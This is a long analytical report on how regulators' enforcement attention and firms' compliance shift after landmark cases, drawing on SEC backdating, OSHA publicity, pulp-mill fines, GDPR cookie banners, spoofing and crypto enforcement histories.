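A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Backdating means recording the grant under an earlier date, when the shares were cheaper, so the option is worth money from the start. The practice is legal if the company accounts for it correctly and discloses it, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Enforcement Trends And Priorities, 2008*.

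In 2005 Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, published a study that pointed to stock option backdating at a significant number of firms. The *Wall Street Journal* built on it with a series in 2006 and 2007 that won a Pulitzer Prize, according to Lie's school, the Tippie College of Business (2021). By 20 July 2006, more than 60 companies had disclosed investigations, but the SEC had not yet brought a backdating case, according to the introduction to a radio commentary by Reich (2006). The SEC and the DOJ then filed their first cases together after a joint press conference. The SEC's backdating investigations peaked at 160 and had fallen to about 80 by November 2007. By then, the SEC had brought civil actions against seven companies and 26 former executives from 15 firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stock Options*.

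The first action of its kind therefore came after much of the attention. It may have prolonged that attention, but it cannot have started it.

Choi, Wiechman and Pritchard (2013), in *Scandal Enforcement at the SEC*, found that the SEC's mix of investigations moved significantly towards backdating and away from other accounting problems during the scandal. (Stephen Choi is not the Hae Mi Choi of the waves study.) The backdating investigations also seemed to get weaker as the scandal went on. Later ones were less likely to target individuals or run alongside a criminal investigation, and more likely to end without a fine or any other action. The stock market also reacted less to news of the later investigations.

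In a working-paper abstract reproduced by Ribstein (2011) in *Illinois Corporate Colloquium*, the authors link the shift to the press, reporting that backdating's share of investigations rose as media scrutiny of it increased. They interpret this as the SEC pursuing marginal but newsworthy cases at the expense of more serious ones, although they acknowledge that they could not test this substitution directly.

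Although the law professor Ribstein had long thought the press exaggerated the scandal, he was not convinced that the cases got weaker. The market may have worked out which companies were involved before the SEC opened its investigations, so each announcement contained less news. The waves study supports this objection. Firms exposed in the first half of a wave lost 16.6% of their share value on the day of the news, compared with 11.8% for those exposed in the second half. But the later firms had already lost more in the months before, as investors marked down the whole industry, and over a full year the two groups lost almost the same (31.9% and 31.5%). The later firms also paid somewhat larger penalties. A smaller share-price reaction is therefore poor evidence that an agency is pursuing weaker cases.

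The other signs of weakness are harder to dismiss, but they could mean only that the SEC took its strongest leads first, as an agency with a fixed budget would. The relevant comparison is between the weakest backdating investigation and the accounting investigation the SEC could have opened instead. One piece of evidence is that the accounting errors in backdating cases shrank over time relative to those in the SEC's other accounting cases. That fits the paper's interpretation, though the size of the error is only one part of how serious a fraud is.

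Ribstein accepted that backdating crowded out other accounting cases, and thought nothing else could explain their decline. But several researchers have found that companies' accounting became more conservative after Sarbanes-Oxley, so there may have been fewer ordinary cases to find by 2006. That would not easily explain a drop that began just as the press coverage rose, so the timing in the study is stronger evidence of crowding out than the decline alone.

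Press coverage also affected private lawsuits. Donelson, Kartapanis and Yust (2021), in *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?*, compared companies that the newspapers covered with others that were similarly likely to have backdated options and to be investigated by the government for it. They concluded that the coverage caused lawsuits with merit, and that the content of the articles mattered, not just the publicity. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2021), they wrote that many of the firms would likely have faced no adverse consequences without the *Journal*'s coverage.

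Their study measures what shareholders' lawyers did, so it does not show that newspapers redirect regulators. It does cast doubt on Choi's ratio of SEC actions to private class actions, which uses lawsuits as a gauge of fraud. If lawsuits rise with press coverage even when the likelihood of fraud is the same, then more coverage can lower the ratio even if neither the SEC nor the companies have changed.

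### A scandal inside the SEC

In the backdating scandal, the press exposed misconduct by companies, so press coverage and known misconduct increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An embarrassment at the SEC itself separates them, because it damaged the agency's reputation without revealing anything about the companies it regulates.

In April 2010 the SEC's Inspector General disclosed that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography on work computers. Members of Congress accused the agency of neglecting the financial crisis. In March 2011 a judge ordered the SEC to name the offices involved, which were the Washington headquarters and six of the 11 regional offices.

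Blann and White's *Caught with their pants down* compares those six offices with the other five, using confidential records of SEC investigations that other researchers had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Its method, difference-in-differences, measures how far the implicated offices departed from their own normal level in a given quarter and subtracts the departure at the other offices. Anything that affected every SEC office equally, such as a new law, drops out of the comparison.

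The implicated offices opened far more investigations of public companies in the quarter when the scandal broke, and again in the quarter after the judge's order. Blann and White later put the increase at about 145%, from two new investigations per office per quarter to about five, in their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* That is roughly 36 extra investigations across six offices and two quarters. Headquarters also opened more than twice as many investigations, but only into companies in the implicated offices' regions. Headquarters' second increase was not statistically significant.

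Both surges lasted about one quarter. The offices also issued more enforcement releases in serious accounting cases. These cases normally take years to prepare, so the offices had probably sped up ones already under way. Blann and White cannot tell how much of the increase came from extra effort and how much from timing.

These results partly support the reputation theory, since an agency under criticism can change what its staff do within weeks, long before any new filing. They also suggest that the effect fades quickly. If a case that embarrassed an agency for ignoring a technology had the same effect, the agency would open a burst of new investigations that quarter and few afterward, unless fresh criticism kept up the pressure.

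The sample is small, however, at eleven offices, and the estimate is not very stable. An earlier draft found that investigations had almost doubled, from two to about four. The study counts only the investigations of public companies that each office opened, and does not measure which subjects the offices chose. The scandal was over pornography, so it gave staff no reason to favour one kind of fraud over another.

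### Investigators moved after 9/11

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the main federal investigator of financial crime, moved agents to counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That shift provides the clearest measurement of how much extra work on one subject reduces work on others.

*The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), an audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, compared fiscal 2000 with fiscal 2004. The number of FBI agents working on white-collar crime fell 21%, from 2,385 to 1,882. The FBI opened 40% fewer white-collar cases, down from 19,893 to 11,901, and the financial-crime matters it referred to federal prosecutors fell from 6,794 to 4,193.

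The FBI cut the positions it allocated to white-collar crime by only 118, but 503 agents left the work, so official plans would have shown less than a quarter of the change. The FBI also cut back more on smaller frauds. At the seven field offices the auditors visited, new bank-fraud cases with losses under $100,000 fell from 490 to 44, while those above that amount fell from 420 to 219. Other agencies did not make up for the FBI's cuts. Federal agencies together referred 1,701 fewer bank-fraud matters to prosecutors, and the FBI accounted for 1,700 of that drop.

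A regulator's falling caseload on a subject does not show that the problem has gone away. *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement* (Nguyen, 2021) compared FBI field offices that shifted towards counterterrorism to different degrees, using differences in the local Muslim population as a source of variation. Offices that shifted more of their effort referred significantly fewer white-collar cases, and their areas saw larger increases in wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions.

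The attacks were a far larger shock than any enforcement case, so the 21% shift in agents is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Researchers could still use the same design to study a landmark case. They would need an agency whose offices responded to the case to different degrees for reasons unrelated to local misconduct, and they would have to examine which subjects the more responsive offices dropped as well as the one they took up.

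A similar shift began in 2025, when the Trump administration moved federal agents to immigration enforcement. *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026) reports that the government diverted about 25,000 agents that year and that investigations of tax schemes fell by 63%. But white-collar prosecutions were already declining. TRAC (2025), a research organisation that compiles federal case records, reported that they were down more than 10% from fiscal 2024 by the end of March 2025, and expected the diversion of FBI agents to deepen the decline. Someone making a simple before-and-after comparison would mistake a decline that had already started for an effect of the immigration drive.

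### New chairs at the SEC

Before 2025, the figures suggest that new chairs of the SEC changed less than their speeches promised. Huffman and Jindra (2025), in *Evidence of SEC Enforcement Activity Around SEC Leadership Changes*, counted the agency's enforcement releases, the public notices it issues about its cases, under four chairs:

| Chair | Period | Average releases per month | Median month | Insider-trading releases per month |
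|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Jo White | April 2013 to January 2017 | 76.3 | 65 | 6.1 |
| Jay Clayton | May 2017 to December 2020 | 74.9 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Gary Gensler | April 2021 to January 2025 | 71.7 | 55 | 4.2 |
| Paul Atkins | April to June 2025 | 25.7 | 24 | 0.4 |

The three chairs before Atkins served under presidents of both parties, and their averages are within 7% of one another. Releases typically rose before a new chair arrived and dipped in the first two full months, so a study of the months around a handover can exaggerate its effect. One case can generate several releases, so these figures are not case counts.

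The mix of cases was just as steady. *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity*, by Huffman and Jindra of Brattle, breaks down the SEC's actions by type. No named category's average yearly share changed by more than about two percentage points from fiscal 2018–2020, under Clayton, to fiscal 2022–2024, under Gensler. Only the share labelled "other" grew much, from about 1% to 6%. But these categories are broad and could hide a change in attention to a particular technology, such as the later reversal on crypto-assets.

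The change in 2025 was much larger. The SEC brought 312 actions in the first half of fiscal 2025, which included the last months of Gensler's term, and 144 in the second. Part of that drop reflects the rush to file before the inauguration, but filing cases earlier in the same fiscal year does not lower the year's total. That total was 456, against an average of 746 in the preceding seven years. The government shutdown began in October 2025, after the fiscal year had ended, so it cannot explain the drop. It probably contributed to the following half-year's low count of 92 actions, for which Huffman and Jindra also point to low staffing.

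The break is clearer in actions against public companies. The SEC brought 56 in fiscal 2025, down 30%, which Cornerstone Research's *Summary of SEC Enforcement Activity* describes as normal for a year in which the administration changes. But the agency filed 93% of them before the change, according to NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%*, which leaves about four for the rest of the year. The 71% fall that Randall reports for fiscal 2026 would leave about 16 for that full year. Cases against accountants and auditors fell from 31 in 2024 to 10 in 2025, well below the first years of the previous two chairs, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*. A normal transition dip therefore explains only part of the decline.

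The new leadership also changed the mix of remaining cases. Multiplying each category's share by the total number of cases gives about 43 cases over securities offerings in the first half of fiscal 2025 and 47 in the second, while cases against broker-dealers fell from about 55 to 10. The SEC kept up its work on offerings as it cut almost everything else. No single case preceded this change, so new leadership is a strong alternative explanation when enforcement shifts after a landmark case filed around the time of an election.

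These shifts are easy to misread because the numbers are small. Insider trading reached a record share of SEC actions in Brattle's tally in fiscal 2026, even though the SEC had issued only one release about it in Atkins's first ten weeks, which looked like a retreat from the subject. Cases over companies' financial reporting made up about 18% of actions in the first half of fiscal 2026 and 10% in the third quarter, according to Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026).

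Huffman and Jindra also published four predictions for fiscal 2026 before the results were in. They expected fewer actions, a larger share against individuals, a larger share concerning the raising of capital, and a larger share with parallel criminal charges. Results from the first half of the year supported the first three. The share with criminal charges fell from 20.1% to 18.5%, a difference of only one or two cases on 92 actions. These results suggest that a change of leadership helps predict the overall direction of enforcement, although total actions were already visibly falling when they made the predictions.

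The SEC's latest changes will take longer to judge. In July 2026 it announced a working group on fraud against small investors, and on 5 August it set up a unit for financial reporting and accounting. According to WilmerHale, SEC leaders regard the past year as a starting point and are encouraging staff to open cases that fit their priorities. If an investigation opened in the accounting unit's first month took 25 months, the average in fiscal 2018, it would lead to a filing in about September 2028.

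## Natural experiments and surveys on how firms react to one publicised penalty

A landmark case can deter other firms from breaking the rules, an effect called general deterrence, and so lower an agency's later caseload even if its staff search just as hard as before. Researchers have better causal evidence for this reaction by firms than for anything regulators do after a first case.

### Press releases about workplace safety

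The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of American workplaces a year. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in three. The releases went to local newspapers and trade journals, but OSHA did not disclose the cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the rule to measure how one release affected other workplaces.

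The method, regression discontinuity, compares cases on either side of a cutoff. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, because the amount depends partly on how tough the inspector was and which standards they checked. But OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger penalty, so any sudden difference between the two groups' neighbours probably came from the publicity.

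The working-paper version, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), reports that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because regional offices did not follow the rule strictly. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces in the same sector within 5 km of a firm just above the cutoff than at neighbours of firms just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection for each release, a 73% reduction from the average of 2.36 among neighbours of firms just below the cutoff. The raw gap between the two groups was 19%, and the 73% figure assumes that crossing the cutoff affected neighbours only through the press release.

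Two checks support that assumption. Johnson found no effect at other, made-up cutoffs. Before 2009, OSHA's offices in New England and the Southeast already used the $40,000 rule. Neighbours there improved when a penalty exceeded that amount, while neighbours in other regions did not.

The effect shrank with distance, to about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Firms in other sectors did not react at any distance. By comparison, an inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the inspected workplace, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

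The published paper equates one press release with 210 inspections, but the 2017 draft gave a figure of at least 40. The draft counted only neighbours within 5 km, about 20 inspections for each release. Slides by Johnson (2022) extend the area to 50 km, where neighbours improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. The figure of 210 is a good guide to how cheap publicity is compared with inspections, but it depends on how many neighbours are counted and how much good an inspection does.

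Johnson also found that the neighbours improved at least as much on other hazards as on those described in the release, which suggests that managers were not simply reading it as a sign of OSHA's priorities. The gains came only in areas with strong unions, where employers probably worried less about the next inspection than about how their own workers would respond to the news.

OSHA sometimes issued a press release for a penalty below the cutoff because the inspector had found a new and little-known hazard. Johnson's method measures only the effect of releases issued because a penalty was above the cutoff, so it leaves out the cases most like a first action against a new technology.

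### One fine and the other mills in the state

OSHA's records show violations only where inspectors went, but American pulp and paper mills must report their water discharges monthly, so researchers can see violations that no official has pursued. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. The authorities imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for 423 violations.

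Shimshack and Ward modelled each mill's chance of violating its permit in a given month, then compared each state's predicted violation rate with and without a fine in the previous year. One additional fine lowered the statewide rate by about 64% in the first year and 27% in the second. The estimates for individual fines ranged from 31% to 75% in the first year. The mill that paid the fine improved only slightly more than the others. Increasing the amount of a fine by 1% lowered violations by only 0.11%. They detected no effect from formal orders and notices without a fine.

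Shimshack and Ward's study is weaker evidence of cause than Johnson's because no rule made the fines close to random. A state that appointed a tougher official might have fined one mill and also put pressure on the rest in ways that do not appear in the data. Shimshack and Ward controlled for inspections, lasting differences between states and national trends, but not for a change in one state's approach to enforcement in a single year. It is less likely that violations merely returned to normal after a bad spell, because unusual spells in their data faded within about three months, and on average more than five months passed between a violation and a fine.

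### What managers remember

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked managers whether they had heard of specific penalties, which neither of the two earlier studies did. They chose eight cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in the second half of 2000. One concerned a Kentucky chemical plant where a corroded pipe released a cloud of acid and 1,000 residents had to leave their homes. They interviewed the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states.

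Only 42% of respondents recognised the case in their own industry. The press had given most such cases little attention. The same team, Kagan, Thornton and Gunningham, sampled 40 EPA press releases for *Tracking Deterrent Messages in Environmental Enforcement* and found that ten received wide coverage. Wide coverage seemed to require a fine above $4 million or an unusually long prison sentence.

Respondents remembered penalties better as a group than individually. In the survey, 89% could recall at least one fine against another company, and 63% said that hearing of a penalty had at some point prompted them to act. Most of those who acted reviewed their existing programmes, and about a third of all respondents had changed equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimated that only 10–20% had acted in response to the particular case. Managers who recognised it were not significantly more likely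 to have acted than those who didn't.

Most respondents believed their firms already complied. Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty mainly reminded these managers to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cheated would be caught. In longer interviews at 34 firms, managers often saw little in common between their own company and the one in the news. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) found that years of steady inspection and enforcement mattered far more to them. Similarly, in a survey by Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, 38% of companies had made changes during a three-year period after hearing about its inspections, and 14% after hearing about penalties against other firms.

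These survey results and the large effects measured by Johnson and by Shimshack and Ward can both be right if the 10–20% of firms that act on a case include most of those that were about to break the rules. Violations can fall sharply even when few firms react. In an average month, just over 2% of the 217 mills in the pollution study were in violation, which is four or five mills, so a 64% fall would mean about three fewer mills in violation each month.

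### Newer tests on data protection fines

The evidence on data protection fines is more recent but weaker. In December 2021 the French authority, the CNIL, penalised Google and Meta because their cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept online tracking, had no "reject" button alongside "accept". Google then changed its banner across the EU. To see how other sites behaved, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries.

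Dimova and colleagues found that, among sites that had a cookie banner throughout, the share with a "reject all" button rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The share was higher where authorities had taken stronger action and issued more guidance. This correlation fits general deterrence, but countries with active regulators may also have publics that care more about privacy, and regulators that fine firms often publish guidance too. One of the researchers works at the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The study's software detected only about half of the banners that people found by hand, though the researchers argue that this did not distort the trend.

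Website owners made most of the improvements. The companies that supply ready-made banners responded little to enforcement, and their products still differed widely: 55% of pages using one popular supplier had a reject button, compared with 13% for another. An authority that fines a famous website may therefore have less influence than one that acts against the suppliers, who could change thousands of sites at once.

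*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examines the CNIL's €50 million fine against Google in January 2019. It compares visits by EU and non-EU users to the same 1,104 websites, so it measures users' behaviour rather than firms' compliance. EU traffic was already falling before the fine and fell most steeply in the months around it. According to the paper, the fine's effect cannot be isolated, because the fine was a single event in the middle of an existing trend.

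### Fewer cases with the same attention

General deterrence makes a falling caseload hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of the firms using a product break a rule, and an agency inspects 100 of those firms at random each year and files a case against every violator it finds, which comes to 30 cases a year. After it wins a landmark fine, violations fall by the amounts Shimshack and Ward estimated, 64% in the first year and 27% in the second. The example assumes the effect is gone by the third.

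| | Year before the fine | First year after | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in violation | 30% | 10.8% | 21.9% | 30% |
| Cases if the agency keeps making 100 inspections | 30 | 11 | 22 | 30 |
| Cases if it doubles to 200 inspections after the fine | 30 | 22 | 44 | 60 |

An analyst who looked only at case counts would conclude that the steady agency had lost interest in the subject and later regained it, although its attention never changed. The agency that doubled its inspections would also seem to have lost interest at first. Its extra effort would show up in the second year, and the analyst might attribute the increase to something that happened in the meantime. The agency would need 278 inspections to keep filing 30 cases in the first year.

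The pattern was similar at OSHA. Violations fell among the neighbours of publicised firms, while the number of planned inspections there barely changed. Inspections that followed a death or serious accident fell by almost half in areas just above the cutoff, because there were fewer such accidents. Even a count of inspections can therefore be misleading if accidents or complaints trigger many of them. Publicity could also raise the count by prompting people to complain about practices they had previously put up with.

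Deterrence should distort case counts less at an agency that has far more violations than it can pursue. The SEC received more than 170 tips, complaints and referrals for each standalone action it filed in fiscal 2025, and would still have received more than 60 per action if that number had been 64% lower. Its case count depends mostly on how many cases its staff can handle, so a drop in cases on one subject is better evidence of a drop in attention than it would be at OSHA.

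The type of violation also affects how quickly cases can fall. A factory that installs a missing guardrail ends the violation that day, but the SEC may still charge a company years after it stops falsifying its accounts. Deterrence therefore probably doesn't explain why so few accounting cases were followed by a wave of others within two years, since much of the misconduct that surfaced in that time predated those cases. Share prices are also a poor gauge of deterrence, because they barely moved at other companies in the industry even when a wave was starting.

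### When the rule is unclear

The mills had permits with numerical limits, and OSHA's standards specify things like guardrails and fixed wiring, so most managers who broke these rules could have known they were doing so. A firm using a new technology may not know what the law requires, so it can learn from a first case both that the authority will act and what the authority thinks the rule is.

The reaction could then be stronger than in the older studies, because firms that believed they were complying would learn that they were not. They would probably fix the particular practice in the case, unlike the neighbouring firms in the OSHA study. Thornton and colleagues also warn that they surveyed American firms more than 25 years after serious environmental enforcement began, and that publicised penalties may matter more when a regime is new. Shimshack and Ward's finding that orders without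 fines had no effect may not apply here either, because an order that applies an old law to a new product for the first time gives firms much more new information than a notice about a known permit limit.

Other factors could weaken the reaction. Managers at established chemical companies readily saw a penalised firm as unlike their own, and an unclear rule makes that easier. Some managers may wait for an appeal before changing anything. OSHA's releases had no effect outside the publicised firm's sector, so a case against a search engine may not influence a hospital that uses similar software. Strong unions seem to have produced OSHA's results, and website users may have no equivalent.

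Growth in a new practice can hide how firms react to a fine. If the number of firms using the practice doubles every year, a 64% fall in the violation rate leaves 72% as many violations after one year. If the rate is only 27% below its original level in the second year, there are 2.9 times as many violations as before the fine. The number of cases could then rise even though the fine deterred violations and the regulator's attention stayed the same.

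Cookie banners are unusual because anyone can check them from outside. An outsider cannot easily check software that screens job applicants, and firms do not have to report the software's errors every month as the mills report their discharges. If cases against such software fell after a landmark fine, firms might have complied or hidden violations better, or the regulator might have turned to other matters. The number of inquiries the agency opened at random, and the share that found a violation, would help separate these explanations.

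## Case histories from finance: spoofing and crypto-assets

Regulators can check trading more easily than they can check hiring software, because exchanges record every electronic order. Finance also has many years of published case counts, which allow comparison of the years before and after the first case against each of two practices that grew up with computerised markets, spoofing and the sale of crypto-assets.

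### Spoofing from Panther to the task force

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. A trader who wants to buy a futures contract cheaply enters a small genuine order to buy, then much larger orders to sell at slightly higher prices. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and one of them sells to the small order. The spoofer then cancels the large orders and can repeat the trick in the other direction. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second.

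The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed after the financial crisis, banned spoofing by name. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published guidance on the ban in May 2013. Two months later it brought the first case, against Panther Energy Trading and its owner, Michael Coscia, who had used an algorithm to place and quickly cancel orders. According to the CFTC (2013), they settled the same day for $2.8 million and a one-year trading ban. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also fined Coscia that day.

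Federal prosecutors charged Coscia in October 2014 with six counts of fraud and six of spoofing, the first prosecution under the ban on spoofing, according to BrokeAndBroker's *Coscia Sentenced to 3 Years In First Spoofing Case* (2016). A Chicago jury convicted him in November 2015. An appeals court upheld the verdict in August 2017 and rejected the argument that the ban was too vague to enforce.

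Lawyers expected the conviction to bring more cases quickly. Jones Day's *Spotlight on Spoofing* (2016) noted that regulators had signalled a focus on spoofing in 2014, and predicted that enforcement would increase in 2016. The CFTC's increase came a year later. *A Look Back on the CFTC's Robust Year in Enforcement* (Kaufman and Unwala, 2019) counted spoofing cases separately up to 2018, while the agency's own reports combine them with other forms of manipulation.

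| Fiscal year | Spoofing cases | Spoofing and other manipulation | All CFTC actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016, yearly average | 1 | – | about 70 |
| 2017 | 9 | – | 49 |
| 2018 | 15 | 26 | 83 |
| 2019 | – | 16 | 69 |
| 2020 | – | 16 | 113 |

Spoofing rose from about 1% of the CFTC's actions to 18% in 2017 and stayed there in 2018. The agency announced its Spoofing Task Force on 29 January 2018, after the shift in attention had begun. On the same day, it announced eight cases against three banks and six individuals. The banks paid $46.6 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and the DOJ charged eight people. CFTC staff must have been working on those cases for some time before the announcement.

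The combined count of 26 for 2018 exaggerates the growth in spoofing cases, because 11 of the 26 were other manipulation cases, five of them about a single interest-rate benchmark. The CFTC also has a September surge like the SEC's. Ten of the 26 cases came between 18 and 28 September, according to the case list in the CFTC's *Annual Report on the Division of Enforcement* (2018).

### Why the increase came in 2017

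The 2010 ban made the later cases possible but does not explain their timing, since it had been in force for years before the number of cases rose. Panther does not explain it well either. If CFTC staff had opened similar matters right after Panther and taken 25 months on each, the SEC's average in fiscal 2018, the cases would have appeared around August 2015. Panther was also a settlement, so no judge had ruled on the agency's reading of the ban.

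Coscia's conviction fits better. A 25-month lag from the November 2015 verdict ends in December 2017, a little after the increase began, so the verdict could account for many of the later cases if the CFTC worked somewhat faster than the SEC. The verdict also raised the odds of winning such cases, as a precedent should. But regulators had signalled their interest in spoofing a year before it, so the prosecution and the later civil cases may both have come from an earlier decision to pursue spoofing.

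As the numbers rose, J. Christopher Giancarlo took over the CFTC in January 2017 and made James McDonald director of enforcement in March. The new leadership can't explain the whole increase, because the CFTC had fined Citigroup $25 million for spoofing on 19 January, the day before the administration changed. McDonald's *Speech of Enforcement Director James M. McDonald Regarding Enforcement trends* (2018) gives part of the credit to one earlier director's team for writing rules under the new law, and to the next director's team for bringing the first cases under them. This looks more like a programme in stages than a chain of cases that Panther set off.

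Two changes under McDonald probably helped raise the numbers further. In mid-2017 the CFTC moved its Market Surveillance Unit, whose analysts search trading data for signs of manipulation, into the enforcement division. It also offered lower penalties to people who reported themselves or informed on others. The trader Kamaldeep Gandhi admitted spoofing in October 2018 and agreed to tell the agency about other people involved, and the CFTC postponed setting his penalty until he had finished cooperating. Cooperation like this can lead directly from one case to another, and the next investigation can start before the first case becomes public.

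The government also lost some spoofing trials, so we can see how it reacted to defeat. In 2018 a jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a precious metals trader and the second person tried on criminal charges over spoofing. Kaufman and Unwala thought prosecutors lacked direct evidence of intent. Flotron later settled the CFTC's civil case for $100,000 and a one-year trading ban. The CFTC brought 14 of its 26 manipulation and spoofing cases that year after the acquittal, though staff had probably begun most of them earlier.

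Prosecutors failed to win a conviction in another spoofing trial in 2019. According to Paul, Weiss, they then charged four traders under a racketeering law written for organised crime. The move to a stronger charge after two failures suggests that the DOJ had already decided that spoofing mattered, since an agency guided only by its chances in court should have cut back.

The trend in the CFTC's attention to manipulation and spoofing depends on the measure. It brought 16 such cases in each of fiscal 2019 and 2020, but their share of all its actions fell from 23% to 14%. According to the CFTC's *FY2020 Annual Report Division of Enforcement*, the 2020 total included 24 small cases from two sweeps over registration and membership failures. Without those cases, the share was 18%. Also in fiscal 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million in the largest spoofing case by far.

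### First cases that led to few others

Insider trading in commodities is a useful comparison with spoofing because the CFTC pursued both under the same leaders, using powers from the Dodd-Frank Act. It punished traders for misusing their employers' confidential information in one case in 2015 and another in 2016. In 2018 it set up a task force on insider trading, as it did for spoofing. It filed two cases over misuse of confidential information in fiscal 2018. The *FY2019 Division of Enforcement Annual Report* (2019) counts four cases in a broader category that also covers unfair allocation of trades and false valuations. That category had one case in fiscal 2020.

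A new statute, new leaders and a task force were therefore not enough to produce a wave of insider-trading cases. The most likely reason is that insider trading is harder to find than spoofing. Spoofing leaves a pattern of placed and cancelled orders in exchange data, and an analyst who has learned to find it for one trader can search for it across the market. To prove insider trading, staff have to show what a particular trader knew and what duty that trader owed to an employer. Insider trading may also have been rarer than spoofing, but the CFTC's counts don't measure how common violations were.

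The SEC's case against the brokerage firm Knight Capital may be another first case that was followed by few others. In 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that stop faulty orders from reaching an exchange. On 1 August 2012 a software error caused Knight's system to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. In October 2013 it paid the SEC a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule.

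After Knight, the SEC brought at least four more market access cases by the end of 2016, against Wedbush, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch. That is a little more than one a year, too few to call a surge. Stock exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator also enforce the rule, so the SEC's count understates the total. Kaufman and Unwala suggest a similar reason for the decline in some of the CFTC's trading cases, which the agency may have left to the exchanges.

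Knight's own loss may also have kept the number of later cases down. The SEC's penalty was less than 3% of what the firm lost from the error, so other brokers had a strong reason to fix their software even without regulatory action. A first case that follows a spectacular accident can therefore have few successors, because the accident itself provides most of the deterrence. Spoofing lacked this deterrent because it made money until the spoofers were caught.

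### The DAO report and the crypto boom

The SEC brought its first crypto case on 23 July 2013, one day after the Panther case, when it charged Trendon Shavers with running a Ponzi scheme in Bitcoin. Ponzi schemes were not new, and lawyers rarely treat the case as a landmark. They usually start instead with a report the SEC published in July 2017 on The DAO, an investment fund run by software. The DAO had sold about $150 million of digital tokens in 2016 before an attacker took about a third of the money.

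In the DAO report, the SEC concluded that the tokens were securities, so anyone selling similar ones might have to register the sale with the agency. The SEC did not charge anyone, but the report still counts as a first-of-kind action against token sales because the agency used a formal power to publish the results of its investigation. Which action was "first" therefore depends on whether the practice in question is crypto-asset fraud or the sale of unregistered tokens.

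In September 2017 the SEC set up a Cyber Unit whose responsibilities included token sales. The DAO report may have encouraged this, but the unit also covered hacking and false information spread online, and the SEC announced it five days after disclosing that hackers had broken into its own filing system. That year the price of Bitcoin also rose from about $1,000 in January to almost $20,000 in December, new tokens drew in billions of dollars, and frauds multiplied.

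The CFTC's record helps to separate the effect of the DAO report from that of the price boom, because the CFTC applies a different law. Kaufman and Unwala found that the CFTC brought one crypto case a year in 2016 and 2017 and several in 2018. The SEC also brought more crypto cases after the boom, but its reading of securities law could not have helped the CFTC win in court. The boom and a spread of misconduct explain both increases better than the DAO report does, although one agency may also have been watching the other.

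A court ruling gave the CFTC a precedent of its own in 2018. The agency had accused Patrick McDonnell of crypto fraud, and he argued that it had no power over virtual currencies. The judge held that they were commodities and that the CFTC could pursue fraud in them even where no futures contract was involved. The number of cases grew slowly after that. The agency brought a record seven in fiscal 2020, and the CFTC (2023) announced another record three years later, after several large crypto firms had collapsed.

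### Ripple and the rise and fall of the SEC's caseload

From July 2013 to the end of 2020, the SEC brought about 75 crypto cases, most of them after the DAO report. In December 2020 it sued Ripple Labs, accusing the company of raising $1.3 billion through unregistered sales of a token called XRP. This was the SEC's most prominent attempt to apply securities law to an established crypto-asset. The yearly counts since then, compiled by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, are as follows.

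| Calendar year | SEC crypto actions | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 | Gary Gensler becomes chair in April |
| 2022 | 30 | The Terra token collapses in May and the FTX exchange in November |
| 2023 | 47 | A judge divides the Ripple case in July |
| 2024 | 33 | Presidential election in November |
| 2025 | 13 | Gensler leaves in January |

The number of SEC crypto cases fell slightly in the year after the Ripple suit, so publicity from the case did not cause an immediate surge. At the SEC's 2018 pace, an investigation opened in January 2021 would have reached court around February 2023, so Ripple could have contributed to the later peak. But Terra and FTX collapsed in 2022 with losses of tens of billions of dollars, and the SEC nearly doubled its crypto unit that May. The SEC charged FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, about a month after the exchange collapsed, and it did not need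 Ripple's example to do so.

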